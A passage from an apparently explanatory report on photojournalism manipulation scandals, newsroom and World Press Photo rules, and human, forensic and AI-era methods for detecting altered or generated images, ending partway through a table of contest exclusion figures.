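Reuters also required every photographer, staff or freelance, to sign the rules or stop working for it, Glocer said in remarks quoted in Little Green Footballs' *Reuters CEO on Adnan Hajj Scandal*. AP's memo had applied only to staff, and Hajj was a freelancer. Reuters promised its desk editors professional Photoshop training. Because critics had also accused photographers in Lebanon of staging pictures, it told photographers to explain in captions when someone had restricted or managed what they could see. In November 2015, it stopped accepting pictures processed from raw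 files and took only JPEGs saved by the camera, according to The Baron's *Reuters bans raw photo formats* (2015).

### Allan Detrich's missing legs

On 30 March 2007 the baseball team of Bluffton University in Ohio played its first game since a bus accident had killed five of its players. The team knelt in front of banners bearing the dead men's names, and several newspapers printed similar pictures. Most showed a pair of legs in jeans below one banner, but the picture by Allan Detrich of the *Toledo Blade* showed only grass there.

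Other Ohio photographers noticed the difference and told Donald Winslow, who edited the National Press Photographers Association's magazine. Winslow called the *Blade*'s executive editor, Ron Royhab, on 4 April, four days after the picture appeared on the front page. When questioned the next day, Detrich said he had made the altered copy for his own wall and sent it by mistake. He resigned on 7 April. Royhab said in *Distorted Picture* (Ricchiardi, 2007) that the paper would otherwise have fired him.

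The *Blade*'s editors had meanwhile gone through his original files and found that he had clearly doctored 79 of the 947 photographs he had submitted since January. He had erased people, tree limbs, electrical wires and light switches, and had added a hockey puck to one sports picture and a basketball to another. The editors traced alterations back to 2002 but found none from the years when he shot film and processed it in the newsroom. Detrich had done most of the work alone in his truck, from which he sent pictures to the desk by phone or wireless connection. The *Blade* responded mainly by spot-checking more pictures and scheduling more time for editors to go over photographers' work with them.

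### The sanctions

The last of the five cases came in January 2014, when AP learned that Narciso Contreras had used Photoshop to remove an object from one of his pictures, a change its 1990 memo already forbade. The agency dismissed him promptly and publicly, and withdrew his pictures from its database (1854 Photography's *Reuters maintains dogged silence on allegations of ‘staged images’*).

By this time employers followed a fairly regular procedure. They questioned the photographer and, where they had the original files, compared the picture with them. If they found an alteration, they ended the photographer's employment, usually within days, told the public, and reviewed the photographer's older work.

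Dismissal alone could not keep anyone out of the trade, because photojournalists need no licence. Another newspaper could have hired Walski the following week, but public naming made that unlikely. After coming out of the desert he told a colleague that "now no one will touch me", and he later started a commercial photography business. Detrich received hate mail. Naming also showed readers and other photographers that the employer enforced its rule, and the *Los Angeles Times* printed the originals as evidence.

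Only organisations that kept a photographer's work on sale could withdraw an archive. An agency could do this to reassure clients quickly about the photographer's other pictures, but it removed honest photographs as well. An agency could also withdraw an archive instead of giving a full account. EPUK pointed out that Reuters did not say whether it had examined Hajj's 920 pictures or what it had found. AP checked nearly 200 pictures Hajj had taken for it between 2003 and 2005 and made no official comment on the result. The *Blade*, by contrast, told its readers how many of Detrich's pictures he had altered.

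The organization that awarded a prize decided whether to withdraw it. The North Carolina association had no power over Schneider's job, but the *Observer* suspended him and clarified its standards after the association took back his awards. Photo contests later used disqualification much more widely.

### Breach or harm

Employers gave similar punishments for alterations that did different amounts of harm. Hajj did more harm than Walski or Contreras, but all three lost their work, and AP withdrew Contreras's archive over one removed object just as Reuters had withdrawn Hajj's over invented smoke and flares. The number of altered pictures also made little difference, since one was enough for Walski and Contreras. The legs that Detrich erased at Bluffton belonged to another photographer behind the fence, and nobody reading about the dead players needed to know she was there. Altering a wildlife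 picture could also get a photographer fired. In February 2012 the *Sacramento Bee* fired Bryan Patrick after a reader questioned his picture of two egrets and a frog, which was a composite. The paper also found two other altered pictures, according to Poynter (2012). Campbell remarked that photographers had lost their jobs for adding or removing content even where the change barely affected a picture's meaning.

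Employers had good reasons to punish any breach of the rule, whether or not it did harm. To judge harm, an editor would have had to decide whether an erased object mattered, often without having been at the scene, while the photographer insisted that it did not. Nearly every accused photographer could have made that defence, because most of these alterations were small improvements in composition. A flat ban also tells photographers in advance what is forbidden. It particularly suits agencies, whose clients would gain little from a promise that any alterations were minor.

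The drawback is that a single lapse is punished as severely as a habit. Walski had no other known offence in a 25-year career, yet he lost his job just as Detrich did after altering 79 pictures in three months. A photographer who has already altered one picture therefore has little more to lose by altering another. Some people thought the penalties excessive. Readers asked Royhab what was wrong with changing a newspaper photograph, and he answered that it was dishonest. On a website for sports photographers, some contributors defended Detrich's right to stay in journalism.

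Employers were also stricter than some of the profession's written rules. The National Press Photographers Association's 2004 code included a duty to preserve the integrity of a picture's content, but banned manipulation only if it could "mislead viewers or misrepresent subjects". Detrich could have argued that removing a stranger's legs neither misled viewers nor misrepresented his subjects.

Toning was treated differently. When the paper had no clear limit on darkening, it suspended Schneider for only three days over pictures darkened until whole people disappeared. After it wrote a limit, it fired him over a picture with a red sky.

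Publications were more lenient about alterations made in their own offices. In October 2005 *USA Today* sharpened an AP photograph of Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, and brightened part of her face, which gave her a menacing stare. After a blogger exposed the change by publishing the original, the paper pulled the picture and admitted in an editor's note that it had broken its own standards. Earlier that year *Newsweek* had put Martha Stewart's head on a model's body for its cover and printed the illustration credit inside the magazine. It responded to the episode by printing such credits on the cover.

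### Thirty-eight written policies

Consumers Union, the publisher of Consumer Reports, had compiled its collection of 38 policies by January 2009. Thirty come from American newspapers or newspaper groups. Campbell calls the full set the codes of 38 American organisations, which is slightly wrong because it includes the BBC. It also includes the photo-sharing site Flickr, which does not produce news.

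Many of the policies are dated 25 September 2003, six weeks after the *Observer* announced Schneider's suspension. Poynter posted them that day, after Irby invited news organisations to send in their rules, and they may have been written earlier. AP submitted its 1990 memo and said it was as valid as ever. The *Journal News* in New York State sent a policy that follows the memo almost word for word, including the line about old values, with its own name in place of AP's.

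Some newspapers had gone further than AP. The *Austin American-Statesman* applied its rules to freelancers and to any picture it bought. The *New York Times*, *Newsday* and the *Sarasota Herald-Tribune* all banned printing a mirror image of a picture, a change the New York University committee had counted as an ordinary darkroom correction in 1992. *Newsday*, whose New York City edition had run the composite of Tonya Harding and Nancy Kerrigan in 1994, now required any photo illustration to be so obviously unreal that no reasonable reader could mistake it for a photograph.

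The large American papers on the list had much the same rule, and at least one had copied it. The collection does not show how many papers had no policy, because those papers had none to send.

### Campbell's survey

Since 2009, World Press Photo's contest rules had allowed only retouching that met the "currently accepted standards in the industry", but nobody had established whether such standards existed across countries. The organization commissioned Campbell in June 2014 to find out. He approached 95 directors of photography, senior photo editors, executives, agency staff and forensic specialists in the 19 countries with the most entrants to that year's contest. Forty-five people from 15 of those countries took part.

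They all said that adding or removing content was unacceptable in news and documentary pictures. Most extended this to nature and sports photographs, which is consistent with Patrick's dismissal over the egrets. Almost anything was allowed in fashion photographs. Some organisations let editors blur faces or number plates where the law or their own judgement required it.

Few of the respondents' organisations had written any of this down. Campbell received only two written policies from outside North America, and many North American organisations also relied on the habits of their photo departments or the convictions of whoever ran them. Yet respondents described unwritten conventions that closely matched the written codes. An Indian respondent referred to "the general notion and standards of the industry everywhere". Since few organisations had a text to copy, the norm must have spread largely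 through daily work, as it had on British national newspapers. The well-publicised dismissals may have helped, although Campbell did not ask about this.

Eleven years after Schneider's first case, the respondents still did not agree on a limit for toning. Campbell suggested, much as Irby did, that toning becomes manipulation once it hides detail.

The survey has several weaknesses. Half of those approached did not take part, and Spain, South Africa, Kenya and Mexico had no respondents at all. Campbell sought out what he called top-quality news organisations and the international agencies, so his findings are little evidence about tabloids, small local papers or government news services. Participants also knew that the questions came from the organiser of the best-known contest in their field, and an editor with a relaxed attitude to cloning had good reason not to reply. Campbell acknowledged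 that his conclusion depended on the number of responses, but thought their uniformity significant. The uniformity probably is significant, at least for the agencies and leading newspapers, since these were the organisations that had been dismissing people.

He also asked what the rules were, which is a separate question from how often photographers followed them. In June 2007, at a National Press Photographers Association meeting in Portland, Oregon, a speaker asked roughly 50 photographers and photo managers whether they had ever worked with colleagues who routinely crossed ethical boundaries. Nearly all raised their hands.

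## How altered photographs were found

In the best-known cases, a reader, a colleague or a rival photographer noticed something odd in a photograph, and an editor then checked it against other pictures. This was enough to find the alteration without forensic software. Newsrooms turned to outside forensic experts mainly when a case was important and disputed.

### Repetition, rival pictures and file data

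Copying part of a photograph makes the same detail appear more than once, which a careful viewer can sometimes notice. A *Hartford Courant* employee caught Brian Walski's composite this way, and a blogger caught the copied smoke in Adnan Hajj's photograph. Repeated smoke or bystanders are good evidence of copying because no two puffs or people look exactly alike. Repeated windows or fence posts are much weaker evidence because builders make them identical.

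Erasing an object may leave no repetition in the image. Allan Detrich covered a person's legs with grass, and the change would have passed if other newspapers had not printed the same scene with the legs in it. This kind of comparison works best at events with many photographers. A photographer working alone usually takes several frames of the same scene within seconds, and the frames before and after show whether an object was really there, so an editor learns more by asking for the whole series than for a single file.

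Cameras and editing software also write metadata into picture files, including the time, the camera model, the exposure settings and often the name of the program that last saved the file. When they had doubts, some of the photo editors in Campbell's survey asked a colleague to open the file and see how the photographer had produced it. A date that conflicts with the caption can expose the caption as false. The name of an editing program proves very little, because nearly every news photographer uses one. Photoshop can keep a log of edits, but Campbell did not consider such records foolproof, and anyone can delete or rewrite metadata with free software.

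These methods probably missed many altered photographs. In a global survey of photojournalists published in the mid-2010s, 25 per cent admitted that they at least sometimes altered the content of their photographs. Some of those pictures were presumably portraits or illustrations, where the rules are looser, but the share of photojournalists is far larger than the few public cases would suggest.

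### What unaided viewers miss

Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017), three psychologists at the University of Warwick, measured how well ordinary people spot altered photographs. In *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, they showed 707 online volunteers ten photographs each. Five were originals, and the other five had a retouched face, an added or removed object, distorted geometry, a wrong shadow, or all of these at once. Nobody saw the same scene twice, and there was no time limit.

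The volunteers classified 66 per cent of the pictures correctly, when guessing would have given 50 per cent. They recognised 72 per cent of the originals and 60 per cent of the altered pictures. When they thought a picture was altered, they had to point to the altered area on a grid of nine squares. They located 45 per cent of the alterations, compared with the 24 per cent expected by chance.

For a second experiment, with 659 people, Nightingale took the photographs herself to be certain nobody had already edited them. Accuracy fell to 62 per cent. This time everyone had to point to a suspect area, even in pictures they thought were genuine, and they located 56 per cent of the alterations, against 17 per cent expected by chance. People seem to do better when asked where a picture might have changed than when asked whether it is real.

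Even so, the volunteers wrongly judged 28 per cent of the originals to be altered in the first experiment and 42 per cent in the second. A photo desk that handles thousands of mostly genuine pictures a day could not work with so many false alarms. Volunteers were also better at noticing physically impossible changes, such as a distorted building, than plausible ones, such as a missing object. Most of the alterations that news photographers lost their jobs over were plausible. An interest in photography made no clear difference, although professional picture editors may do better.

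Shadows and reflections, which people often cite as signs of an altered photograph, are little help to untrained viewers. Nightingale, Wade and colleagues (2019) ran seven experiments for *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* and found that larger errors were easier to notice, but detection was poor overall.

Software can now redraw part of a photograph from a written instruction, a technique called inpainting. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) includes a test in which 153 people from ten countries judged single pictures. They recognised 71.6 per cent of real photographs and 63.8 per cent of those with an inpainted area. Inpainting also slightly changes the rest of the picture, and when the researchers removed those side effects, recognition of the edited pictures fell to 56.2 per cent. These figures are close to the 72 and 60 per cent that the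 Warwick team found for hand-made changes. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different pictures, but it suggests that viewers already had trouble recognising edited photographs before AI. AI has mainly increased the number of people who can make a convincing edit.

Deng (2026), in *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, tracked the gaze of 59 people through their webcams while they looked for AI edits. In one picture, AI replaced a dog with either a cat or a toaster. Viewers looked longer at large edits than at small ones, but whether they recognised an edit depended mainly on how plausible it was. They often looked straight at a plausible replacement and judged the picture genuine. They answered correctly in 841 of 1,704 views of edited pictures, or about half.

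People's success at spotting pictures made entirely by AI varies widely. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 people to tell real photographs of the kind used in consumer disputes, such as damaged cars and spoiled food, from AI versions of the same scenes. Participants were right 64.8 per cent of the time. They caught 93 per cent of the pictures from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5 per cent of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image, which is no better than guessing. They also rejected more than a third of the real photographs. The slowest fifth of answers were less accurate than the fastest fifth. Participants could not zoom in, as an editor would.

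In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people averaged 54 per cent accuracy on pictures chosen to be difficult. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 people averaged 85 per cent on portraits, with AI examples from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Accuracy depends heavily on the pictures and the generator, so no single percentage describes how well people detect AI images.

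Training helps people detect generated images. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on faces from five generators and taught them which flaws to look for. Their accuracy improved for most generators, and it had not declined significantly among the 342 who returned five months later. Faces from newer generators were not always harder to detect. Training on one generator's flaws usually worked better than general training, so a newsroom would have to keep updating its courses. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) also reports gains among professionals, who judged 40 pictures in each phase of the experiment.

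### Searching for duplicated regions

Forensic software looks for traces that editing leaves in the numbers that make up a picture, including traces too faint to see. It can search for duplicated regions like those the blogger spotted by eye in the smoke in Hajj's photograph.

*Exposing Digital Forgeries by Detecting Duplicated Image Regions* (Popescu and Farid, 2004) describes a program that divides a picture into overlapping squares of 8 by 8 pixels. A small picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 255,025 such squares, and checking every pair would take more than 32 billion comparisons. The program instead writes each square as a row of numbers and sorts the rows, much as a dictionary sorts words, so that similar squares end up near each other.

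Saving a picture as a JPEG changes a cloned patch and its source slightly differently, so a search for exact matches would often fail. The program therefore reduces the 64 brightness values in each square to about 32 numbers that preserve nearly all the variation, and rounds them before sorting. It then compares each row with its near neighbours in the sorted list and records the distance and direction between the two squares in the picture, called the offset. Because squares in a cloned patch all have the same offset from their source, while the offsets of accidental matches vary, the program keeps only offsets that occur at least 128 times. It also ignores very short offsets, because adjoining bits of sky look alike, and marks the matching areas on a map for the analyst.

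Popescu and Farid tested this on 100 pictures in which they had copied a random square to another place. The method worked very well except when the copied square was small and the file was heavily compressed. With their settings, it would also miss any cloned square 18 pixels wide or smaller, because such a patch contains at most 121 of the small squares the method compares, which is below the threshold.

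A forger can defeat this version of the search by rotating or enlarging the patch before pasting it, although later programs that match distinctive points are better at detecting such copies. The search also finds nothing if the added material comes from another photograph. It might well have missed Walski's composite, because the civilians who appeared twice came from two frames taken moments apart and so were not exact copies. The search can also flag permitted edits, since removing a large dust spot with the cloning tool duplicates a patch of background.

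### Traces of repeated JPEG compression

JPEG files are small because the format rounds off detail. Software splits the picture into squares of 8 by 8 pixels and converts each into 64 numbers that describe its coarse and fine patterns of brightness. It then divides each number by a fixed step and rounds the result. Higher-quality settings use smaller steps. Editing a JPEG and saving it again repeats the process, often with different steps.

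Suppose the camera used a step of 5 for one of these numbers. When software reopens the file, that number will be about 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 and so on. If the editing program then saves the file with a step of 3, it divides these values by 3 and rounds them to 0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 10. Hardly any square will have a value of 1, 4, 6 or 9, though a picture saved only once with a step of 3 would have plenty of them. An analyst who counts the values across thousands of squares sees gaps at regular intervals and concludes that someone saved the file twice. If the gaps are missing from only one area, that area may have come from another file.

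This method is weak for news pictures because almost everyone saves them more than once. The camera, the photographer's laptop, the agency desk and the client's website may each compress the same picture, so two saves are not evidence of wrongdoing. A heavily compressed final save can wipe out the earlier traces, and resizing changes the grid of squares. A composite made from raw files and saved once as a JPEG has no earlier JPEG traces.

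Campbell concluded that forensic software could reliably detect whether a file was a camera original, which made it useful for checking pictures from social media. He thought it was much less suitable for professional work, because nearly every published picture has undergone some permitted processing.

### Breaks in the colour pattern

Camera software fills in each pixel's missing colours from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing that leaves a regular pattern. If the camera gave a red-filtered pixel its green value by averaging the four green neighbours, an analyst who repeats the calculation gets the same value. At the next pixel the sensor measured green directly, and the average of its neighbours will usually differ slightly from the measured value. Across an untouched picture, small and larger errors alternate like the squares of a chessboard. Real cameras use more complicated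 formulas, which the analyst has to estimate from the picture.

Ferrara, Bianchi and colleagues (2012), in *Image Forgery Localization via Fine-Grained Analysis of CFA Artifacts*, built a tool that uses this pattern to separate original from forged areas. They assumed that tampering removes the pattern, so a pasted or blurred area would appear as a patch without it. But if a piece pasted from another camera's photo happens to line up with the surrounding pattern, the pattern may continue across it.

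Resizing the whole picture usually destroys the pattern, because software recalculates every pixel from several others. JPEG compression discards much of the fine detail that the method needs, and a blank white sky has no useful errors to measure. But resizing leaves its own traces. *Exposing digital forgeries by detecting traces of re-sampling* (Popescu and Farid, 2005) showed that scaling or rotating creates regular relationships between neighbouring pixels, which a program can find in any part of a picture. This could expose a person who had been enlarged to fit a new scene. However, the paper demonstrated this on uncompressed and lightly compressed files, and publishers routinely resize whole pictures and compress them much more.

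A forger can also display a finished fake on a good monitor and photograph the screen, which produces a genuine camera file. Campbell argued that beating forensic tests took so much skill, time and risk that successful faking had become a job for experts. This applied only to pictures that someone tested, and few news organisations ran such tests routinely.

Newer detectors learn from examples of AI images, and they perform poorly on images from generators missing from those examples. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), an existing detector, B-Free, was right 98.9 per cent of the time on images from an early version of the image generator Stable Diffusion and 60.2 per cent on those from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Localized Deepfakes*, found that detectors trained on wholly AI-made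 pictures could reliably find medium and large edits to real ones. However, many of the erasures for which photographers lost their jobs were small.

General AI models that can interpret pictures are also inconsistent at detecting fakes. According to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the best now beat young adults at spotting such portraits. But the four models that Tan and colleagues tested caught, on average, only 5.9 per cent of the pictures made by Gemini-3-Pro-Image, though they never called a real photograph fake.

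### Paul Hansen's funeral picture

In February 2013, World Press Photo gave its photo of the year award to Paul Hansen of the Swedish newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*. His picture showed mourners in Gaza carrying two children, killed by an Israeli missile strike, to their funeral. Some critics thought the light looked unnatural. In May, Neal Krawetz, a computer forensics specialist, argued on his blog that the picture was a composite. The technology site ExtremeTech called it "almost certainly a composite of three different photos", as the American public radio station WUKY (2013) reported.

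PetaPixel's *Forensics Analyst Claims That the World Press Photo Winner is a Composite* (2013) gives Krawetz's reasons. The picture's dimensions did not match the camera's, so someone had cropped or resized it. The light on the mourners' faces did not seem to match the position of the sun. In error level analysis, the people in the middle also appeared much brighter than other parts of the picture. According to *A Touch Too Much?*, a post on the blog of the camera shop Unique Photo, the accusation also relied on editing data attached to the file.

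Error level analysis means saving a JPEG again at a known quality and mapping how much each part changes. Parts with the same history should change by similar amounts, so an area that stands out may be a later addition. But sharp edges and fine texture also change more than smooth areas, and so do parts that a photographer has lightened or sharpened, so the map alone cannot show whether a face was pasted in or only brightened.

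World Press Photo gave Hansen's raw file to outside experts, including Hany Farid and Kevin Connor, and published their conclusion two days after Krawetz's post. They had compared the raw file with the published JPEG and found retouching of colour and tone, overall and in particular areas, but "no evidence of significant photo manipulation or compositing" (JTA's *Press photo group stands by accused Gaza photographer* (2013)). Eduard de Kam, another photography expert, reached the same conclusion from the raw file. Farid told *The Telegraph* that there had been "a fair amount of post production", with some areas made lighter and others darker (Dartmouth's *World Press Photo Denies Winner Was a Fake (The Telegraph)* (2013)).

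Hansen's own explanation accounts for much of the confusion. He said he had processed the same file three times with different settings and combined the results to balance the uneven light (Popular Photography's *Experts Confirm “Integrity” of 2013 World Press Photo Award Winner*). Someone with only the published copy could easily mistake the result for a combination of three different photographs.

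Krawetz had detected real processing, but he could not tell from the published copy whether it had changed the content. Comparing that copy with the raw file settled the question within days, because the raw file showed who and what had been in front of the camera. World Press Photo required a similar comparison for finalists in its next contest. An outside critic can make this comparison only if the photographer or publisher releases the file. According to 1854 Photography's *World Press Photo controversy*, Facebook users shared ExtremeTech's article making the accusation 17,000 times and World Press Photo's clarification 130 times.

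Campbell recorded that critics kept calling the picture "overcooked" after the comparison. The experts could not settle whether the toning was excessive, because the profession had no agreed limit.

### Cameras that signed their own pictures

Camera makers had tried to prevent such disputes. In the 2000s, some professional cameras could use a secret key stored in the camera to calculate a short code from each new picture file. Software later recalculated the code, and the two codes did not match if anyone had changed the file.

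These systems failed because the camera had to contain the key. Security researchers extracted keys from cameras and used them to attach valid codes to doctored pictures, which the manufacturers' software accepted as genuine. Manufacturers could not easily replace the keys in cameras they had already sold.

The codes would have had limited value in newsrooms even if the keys had stayed secret. Cropping or lightening a picture made its code invalid just as cloning did, so an agency could verify only the untouched file, and readers could not verify the published version. Newer provenance records are designed to solve this by also recording permitted edits. A valid code also could not show that the scene was unstaged, or that the photographer had not photographed a screen.

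### Reuters' rule on raw files

Reuters took a simpler measure in November 2015, when it banned pictures processed from raw files. A pictures editor announced the worldwide change of policy to freelance photographers in an email, reproduced in PetaPixel's *Reuters Issues a Worldwide Ban on RAW Photos* (2015). Under the policy described in the email, photographers could still shoot raw files if they took JPEGs at the same time, and could do minimal processing on the JPEGs, such as cropping and correcting levels.

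Reuters said it banned raw photos because photographers can send camera JPEGs faster, without converting a raw file first, and because raw files leave more room for manipulation. "Our goal is not to artistically interpret the news," a spokesman said, according to Engadget's *Reuters bans RAW photos in questionable bid for authenticity* (2015). Raw files typically record at least 4,096 levels of brightness, while JPEGs record only 256. A photographer can therefore recover far more detail from the shadows of a raw file, or darken a sky more smoothly, before the picture visibly degrades.

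Forensic researchers had reason to find the rule odd. The IEEE Signal Processing Society noted that specialists usually regard uncompressed images as better evidence of manipulation because they hold much more detail. Reuters' own test for darkened shadows also referred to what was visible in the raw file, yet the email did not ask photographers to keep one. An editor could still ask for the camera's JPEG and compare the submitted picture with it, which would expose cloning just as well as a raw file would. But a camera JPEG already includes the manufacturer's contrast and colour settings, so it is a poorer guide to what the sensor recorded.

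The rule mainly limited toning. It did little to stop photographers from adding or removing content, because cloning in smoke, as Hajj did, is as easy in a JPEG as in a picture made from a raw file.

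## Photo contests demand the original file, 2009 to 2026

World Press Photo had already been requiring original files from its finalists for two years when Reuters restricted raw files. Analysts compare each finalist's original with the picture entered in the contest, a check that newsrooms mostly made only after somebody had complained. World Press Photo has published many of the results.

### The 2009 rule and a missing foot

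World Press Photo held its contest for half a century without a rule on manipulation. Its first rule took effect in 2009, according to its *Why manipulation matters*. The rule banned any change to the content of an image and allowed only retouching that met the industry's accepted standards at the time. The 2010 contest was the first to require raw files from photographers whom the judges suspected of breaking the rule, according to PetaPixel's *World Press Photo Disqualifies Winner* (2010).

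That year Stepan Rudik, a Ukrainian photographer working for the Russian agency RIA Novosti, won third prize in sports features for a black-and-white series about street fighting in Kiev. After announcing the results, World Press Photo learned of a problem, asked for his raw files, and found that he had removed something from one picture. It withdrew the prize on 3 March. Photoxels' *Image Alteration Results in World Press Photo Disqualification* (2010) reproduces the announcement.

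Rudik admitted erasing part of the foot of someone in the background. He told Amateur Photographer that he accepted the decision but had not "made a significant alteration or removed any important informative detail". He was probably right that nobody needed the foot to understand the fight, but World Press Photo disqualified him, taking the same position as the *Toledo Blade* had on the legs Detrich erased.

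The jury had given Rudik a prize without noticing anything wrong. If contests checked files only when someone was suspicious, someone first had to see that a small piece of the background was missing, which people are bad at.

### Checking every finalist

World Press Photo changed its procedure after the 2013 dispute over Paul Hansen's funeral picture. From 2014, every photographer whose entry reached the second-to-last round had to submit the original file. The judges disqualified about 8 per cent of the entries at that stage, according to British Journal of Photography's *Eight percent of final World Press Photo entries were manipulated and disqualified*. Gary Knight, who chaired the jury, called the changes "materially minute but ethically significant". One photographer had a whole story disqualified because of one altered picture, and Knight thought the photographer could have avoided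 the need to alter it by bending his knees a little more when he took it.

The first year's check was less thorough than the new rule implied. Lars Boering, World Press Photo's managing director, said in an interview for *What Happened At the World Press Photo Contest?* (Crawford, 2015) that the technicians had examined only suspicious pictures in 2014. In 2015 they examined them all.

The 2015 contest received 97,912 pictures from 5,692 photographers. The jury threw out 20 entries from the second-to-last round, roughly a fifth of those checked. Sports stories were the most affected category, where the jury awarded first and second prizes but had no entry left for third.

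Michele McNally, the director of photography at the *New York Times*, chaired that jury. *The problem with World Press Photo's contest* (Berman, 2015) quotes her as saying that the jurors had believed in many of the disqualified pictures and might have published them. Patrick Baz of AFP, who also took part in the judging, said that some of the biggest names in photography were responsible, according to iMediaEthics' *World Press Photo Entries*. British Journal of Photography's *Image manipulation hits World Press Photo* reports that Bob Martin, a sports photographer on a specialist jury, described the retouching as very good.

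The Warwick experiments left open whether professionals would spot altered pictures more reliably than ordinary volunteers. The 2015 jurors were picture editors and photographers, but they passed these entries through several rounds and needed the original files to find the alterations. The comparison is imperfect because the jurors were looking for good pictures, not flaws.

### The rules rewritten for 2016

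Nobody on the 2015 jury defended erasing objects from photos. Toning was harder to judge because jurors had to apply the industry's accepted standard, and Campbell had found the year before that the industry had no agreed limit. McNally said a finding might offend the jury's taste and still meet the standard. Martin asked what a jury should do about increased contrast, darkened corners, or dodging and burning, now that Photoshop had replaced the darkroom.

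McNally thought the darkroom was the wrong comparison. "Digital is not film, it is data," she said, and it needed its own clear rules. Campbell, secretary to the jury in 2014 and 2015, wrote on Twitter on awards day that any processing that did not add or remove content was a matter of aesthetic judgement and broke no contest rule. Photo Editor's *World Press Photo Sets the Bar for Allowed Image Adjustments* (2015) called this a major departure from the old darkroom standard.

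World Press Photo spent 2015 consulting photographers, editors and publishers, and announced new rules that November. Campbell, who worked on the rules as a consultant, wrote in *Securing the Credibility of Photojournalism* that the team had kept the words "truth", "objectivity" and "reality" out of its public presentations because they tended to shut down debate. He preferred to ask what people want a news picture to do. If they want it to serve as evidence, it has to be accurate and fair, and someone has to check it.

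*The 2016 Photo Contest* (2016) set out World Press Photo's new rule on alteration, which barred "adding, rearranging, reversing, distorting or removing people and/or objects" within the frame. Photographers could still crop, and could remove sensor dust or scratches on scanned negatives. The rule on toning let them change colours and convert to black and white, but not shift colours so far that they diverged from the originals, or change brightness, contrast or colour so much that people, objects or backgrounds disappeared.

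The rule therefore no longer referred to industry standards and set roughly the limit that Irby had proposed after Patrick Schneider's first case. Under the rule, hiding something the camera recorded counts as removing it, and anything short of that is a matter of taste. The clause on colour fits less well with Campbell's 2014 argument that a digital picture has no original to diverge from. It also lets a photographer remove all the colour from a picture but not change any one colour too much. The most likely defence is that viewers can see that a picture is black and white but cannot tell that an orange sky was originally grey.

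World Press Photo has since widened the toning rule and given the jury more discretion. In 2018 the rule still referred to hidden backgrounds, and to objects or people in them. In the *Technical Report 2020 Photo Contest* (2020), it covered any change that "significantly" altered content by hiding information anywhere in the picture, and left the jury to decide what was significant.

### How analysts compare the files

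In the 2026 contest, six regional juries first reduced the entries to between 50 and 62 per region, and a global jury of seven then cut them again. Photographers still in the contest had to supply their original files early in the year or lose their chance of a prize.

World Press Photo accepts a raw file on its own, according to its *Verification process*. A photographer who shot only JPEGs must send the file straight from the camera, along with at least the three frames before it and the three after. Smartphone users must also send seven frames, emailed directly from the phone. Film photographers send unedited scans and a contact sheet, which shows the neighbouring frames in order. World Press Photo does not explain why it asks for more frames with a JPEG than with a raw file, but the rule makes sense. Anyone can edit a JPEG and save it again as a JPEG, whereas altering seven consecutive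 frames consistently would be laborious.

Two independent analysts then examine each entry. Boering told Crawford that they work separately so that one may catch what the other misses, and that the work is slow because they do it by hand. World Press Photo's *How is manipulation detected?* describes the procedure.

The analysts open the entry and the original file in Photoshop as two layers, then resize and align them until the pictures line up, which also accounts for any cropping. When they switch the top layer on and off, a lamp post or shadow that exists in only one version appears and disappears.

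Next they use Photoshop's blending modes, which calculate a new image from two layers. Difference mode, for example, subtracts one picture's values from the other's at every pixel. Where the two match, the result is zero, which appears black. Ordinary toning leaves a faint, even residue, while an erased object shows up as a shape.

They view the pictures at full size, with one pixel of the photograph filling one pixel of the screen. A 24-megapixel picture is about 6,000 pixels wide, roughly three times the width of an ordinary high-definition monitor. Shrinking it to fit would merge about ten pixels into one and could hide a small repair.

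To check toning, the analysts compare the two histograms. Suppose a photographer has darkened a crowd behind a speaker until it is solid black. The original's histogram will include many different dark tones, while the entry's will have a spike at pure black instead. The analysts may also lighten the original file to see whether the toning removed people from the picture or only a wall, which may not matter.

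This procedure is much simpler than the forensic methods experts use on published copies, and it also finds material pasted in from a different photograph. It cannot detect staging. World Press Photo leaves that to fact-checkers, who examine the captions and circumstances of the winning pictures.

### Who decides, and what a photographer loses

The analysts tell the global jury before the final round which pictures photographers have changed and how, but they do not exclude anybody. Under World Press Photo's *Judging Procedures 2026 Contest*, the organisation itself excludes any entry in which the photographer has added, moved or removed something, and the global jury discusses any report of excessive toning and decides whether the entry stays.

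The jury used to decide both cloning and toning cases. In 2016 and 2017, the analysts' findings went first to the photographers, who had 36 hours to respond, and the jurors read every response in full. The jurors confirmed exclusions for cloning with little debate. For toning, the jury secretary proposed a separate motion against each entry, the jurors argued about it, and at least five of the seven had to vote for exclusion.

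In 2018 World Press Photo began automatically excluding entries in which analysts had clearly detected cloning, according to its *Technical Report 2018 Photo Contest* (2018). It informed the jury but no longer asked the photographer for an explanation first. This makes sense because comparing the two files shows whether an object has been removed, and an explanation can't change that. But photographers can't point out a mistake before the decision. In 2026 the analysts contact entrants only if they have technical questions, and entrants then have 24 hours to answer. Photographers learn of an exclusion after World Press Photo has announced the winners.

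Photographers who altered content may also lose all their other entries in that year's contest. The penalty for excessive toning is lighter. If the jury excludes one over-toned picture from a story, it can let the remaining unmanipulated pictures taken in the contest year compete as single images.

The rules in force in 2018 also barred photographers from entering for five years after a second exclusion. Two photographers received that ban in 2018, and two others the year before. The ban gave photographers with one exclusion a reason to stop, unlike the newspapers' practice of dismissal for a first known offence. The 2026 entry rules do not include the ban.

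### The exclusion figures

World Press Photo published little about its checks until 2016, when it began issuing technical reports. The table combines figures from those reports with the 8 per cent that the contest gave for 2014. "Alteration" includes everything the reports call cloning.

| Contest | Entries checked | Excluded for alteration | Excluded for toning | Total excluded | Share of entries checked |
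|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | not given | not given | not given | not given | about 8% |
| 2015 | 100 | 12 | 8 | 20 | 20% |
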